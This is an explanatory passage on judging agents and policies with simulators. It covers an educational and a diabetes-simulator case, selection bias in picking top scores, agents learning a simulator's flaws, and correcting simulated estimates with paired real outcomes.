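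The researchers later used the matrix to choose a policy for a new experiment. The models predicted that the new policy would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted at least one point. In the experiment, which had 220 pupils, the average score was 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the old one. Pupils improved slightly more since the first test under the new policy, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but the difference was not significant.

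The new policy began with the exercises that earlier pupils had finished fastest, but those pupils had usually done many other exercises first. Pupils who were given the same exercises at the start took much longer. No model in the matrix accounted for the effect of exercise order on completion time. The new pupils also came from a different population than the earlier ones. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence when they share an assumption that may not hold under the new policy.

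Offline evaluation has also led to real improvements. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used it to choose policies for a fractions game, then tested the best ones with 2,000 students. The adaptive policy did significantly better than both a random order and one designed by experts, and raised the researchers' measure of achievement by 32 percent. That measure was based on progress in the game, which can be observed quickly but is not the same as what students remember months later.

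### A diabetes simulator with a limited purpose

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. A closed-loop controller reads a glucose sensor and decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator for testing such controllers. The simulator contained 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

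*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) reports that the regulator accepted the simulator only as a test that could replace animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop control, the stage before tests on people. The simulator also reproduced the errors of three glucose sensors and the behaviour of two insulin pumps, so it tested a controller along with the flaws of its equipment. Researchers can discard a controller that fails on virtual patients, but one that passes still needs human trials.

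Those later trials were necessary because low blood sugar, which can be dangerous, was much more frequent in closed-loop trials with patients than in the simulator. The simulator therefore made controllers look safer than they were in this respect. Its developers revised it and compared it with glucose records from a clinical trial.

The regulator's decision is a useful precedent for deciding which uses a simulator is good enough for. A subscription company could likewise use a simulator to reject poor agents but require a real trial before letting any agent handle all of the company's customers. The diabetes case is much less informative about late outcomes. A controller affects blood sugar within hours, but damage to the eyes or kidneys takes years to develop, so a good match with short glucose records does not test a simulator's predictions of that damage.

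### Why the best of many scores is too high

A company that scores many agents and picks the one with the highest score will usually overestimate how well that agent will do, even if its simulator has no overall bias. Suppose 20 agents all have a true renewal rate of 55 percent, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 9.3 points too high on average, so the company will expect a renewal rate of about 64 percent instead of 55.

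This selection error grows with the number of agents compared. It averages 2.8 points for the better of two agents, 5.8 for the best of five, 12.5 for the best of 100 and 16.2 for the best of 1,000. A fast simulator makes it easy to try a thousand versions of a prompt, so the problem is more serious there than in live trials.

If the agents really do differ, choosing the top score still helps, but less than it appears to. Let σ_t be the standard deviation of the agents' true renewal rates and σ_e that of the errors. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true advantage of an agent over the average is its measured advantage multiplied by

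σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²).

If both standard deviations are 5 points, this fraction is one half. The highest-scoring of 20 agents will then score about 13.2 points above average but really be only about 6.6 points better than average.

Scoring the winner again removes the error that came from chance in the simulated runs. It does not remove errors in the simulator's rules, because a simulator that overestimates the benefit of training sessions will do so in every run. To detect those errors, the evaluator needs real outcomes or a simulator built on different assumptions.

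Selection also affects the simulators. If a company tries 20 versions of a simulator and keeps the one that best matches last year's renewals, part of that match is luck. The company needs to check the chosen version against outcomes it didn't use to make the choice.

### Agents that learn a simulator's flaws

The errors in the previous example were independent of the agents' decisions. But when developers train an agent in a simulator, it learns to favor decisions that the simulator overvalues.

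In the earlier example, each discount adds 6 points of goodwill and later takes away 10. If the simulator leaves out the later drop, an agent that gives one discount to a customer who starts at 55 scores 61, which is 10 points too high. Training in this simulator teaches the agent to give more discounts. If it gives her three, all of which end before day 90, it scores 73 while her real chance is 43 percent, so the error has tripled even though the simulator's rule has not changed.

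To detect this, developers can periodically test the agent in a second simulator that they never use for training. If the training score keeps rising while the second simulator's score stalls or falls, the agent is probably learning the first simulator's flaws. The method fails if both simulators leave out the same drop.

Adapting a model somewhat to a simulator can still make its evaluation more accurate. A robot model trained on real camera images may fail in a simulator only because the simulated images look unfamiliar. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, the average rank correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.700 to 0.875 after the five models were trained briefly on demonstrations from REALM.

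Training with ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall agreement with reality. With 20, the simulator was worse than with no adaptation at showing which kinds of change would harm the models. The researchers think the models had adapted too closely to the simple simulated tasks and had become less sensitive to changes such as new wording. They could identify ten as the best number only because they had real results for comparison.

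### Correcting a score with paired cases

Real outcomes can correct a simulator's score as well as test it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction-powered inference, which combines many predictions with a few real results. A paired case is one the evaluator has observed both in reality and in the simulator.

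Let Y be a real outcome and f the simulator's result for the same case. With N simulated cases and n paired ones, the estimate is

Ĵ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first average is the simulator's score, and the second measures the simulator's error on the pairs. Suppose the simulator predicts that 70 percent of 10,000 customers would renew with the new agent. For 100 other customers whom the agent has served, it predicts 66 percent, but only 58 percent renewed. The simulator was 8 points too high on these customers, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62 percent.

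The estimate is higher than the real 58 percent because the method adds the 4-point difference between the simulator's rate for customers in general, 70 percent, and its rate for the 100 paired customers, 66 percent. That difference suggests that the paired customers were harder to keep than average.

Whether the adjustment is worth making depends on how well the simulator can tell which customers will renew. The standard error of the estimate is

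√( s_f² / N + s_d² / n ),

where s_f is the standard deviation of the simulated results and s_d that of the differences Y − f. The table shows three ways in which the same averages of 66 and 58 percent could arise, if every result is simply a renewal or not.

| Pairs in which simulation and reality differ | Correlation | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 0.76 | 62% | 55 to 69% |
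| 24 of 100 | 0.50 | 62% | 52 to 72% |
| 48 of 100 | about 0 | 62% | 48 to 76% |

Without the simulator, the 100 real outcomes give an estimate of 58 percent, with an interval from 48 to 68 percent. The correction makes the interval clearly narrower when 12 pairs differ, hardly changes it when 24 do, and widens it when 48 do. In the last case, the simulator's prediction that the paired customers were harder to keep is just noise. Simulating a million customers would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

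An evaluator can reduce this risk by using only part of the adjustment. The estimate becomes 58 + λ(70 − 66), where λ is 1 for the full correction and 0 for the real outcomes alone. The best λ depends on the correlation, but the evaluator has to estimate that from the same few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tested a related method, its intervals could miss the true value more often than they should.

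### What the correction saved in robot trials

Badithela and colleagues applied their method to a robot arm that picks up objects. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single toy tomato, and they wanted to know how well it would handle about 120 different objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, giving partial credit for grasping the object without placing it correctly.

With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulated ones, the correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.72. The method's 90 percent interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Reaching the same width took over 25 percent fewer real trials with the simulator than without it. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent.

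The correlation fell to about −0.05 when the researchers left out one of that policy's four starting positions, and the simulator then gave no benefit. The omitted position was the hardest, both in reality and in the simulator. Among the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which attempts would go better. A company might have the same problem if its simulator can separate loyal customers from wavering ones but cannot predict which wavering customers will stay.

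The researchers improved the pairs by averaging simulated attempts from 20 starting points close to each real one. For renewals, the evaluator could simulate each paired customer many times and use the share of runs in which she renews. This removes some random variation from f, but the customer's real decision remains partly unpredictable, so the correlation may stay low.

### Using a small early deployment

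The subscription company can collect pairs by letting the new agent handle 100 randomly chosen customers while the old agent keeps the rest. After 90 days, the evaluator runs the simulator on each of the 100 customers' records from day 1, with no later data, and compares the result with the customer's actual decision. If the correlation is 0.76, as in the best case above, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 210 real customers.

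The method requires fewer customers but no less time, because the company still has to wait until day 90 for the first pairs. Until then, it could use a surrogate index, but any error in the index would carry over into the correction.

The paired customers must come from the same population as the simulated ones. If managers give the new agent only their friendliest customers, the 100 pairs will not show how wrong the simulator is about the others. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition. They took most of their additional simulated objects from a public library, though they first removed types that had no counterpart among the real objects.

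Suppose the simulator overstates renewals by 2 points for loyal customers and by 14 for wavering ones. With equal numbers of each, the average correction is the 8 points in the example. If the company enters a market where 80 percent of customers are wavering, the average correction should be 11.6 points. The evaluator can calculate this by correcting each group separately, if the error within each group stays the same. Each group's correction is less certain because it uses only some of the pairs.

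A correction for one agent may also be wrong for the next. In the simulator that leaves out the end of discounts, the score was 10 points too high for an agent that gave one discount and 30 points too high for an agent that gave three. Subtracting 10 points from the second agent's score would still leave it 20 points too high. After a major change to an agent, the correction therefore needs new pairs.

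Changes outside the company are harder to account for. Suppose a competitor halves its prices just after the trial, and the new agent's true renewal rate falls from 62 to 52 percent. The corrected estimate is still 62 percent, with an interval from 55 to 69, and nothing in the calculation reveals the change. To detect it, the company can keep assigning a few randomly chosen customers to the agent every week and check whether the simulator's error on recent pairs is growing. Some of the effect will show up quickly, as customers already near day 90 make their decisions. But the first customers for whom the competitor was cheaper throughout the 90 days will not decide until 90 days after the price cut.
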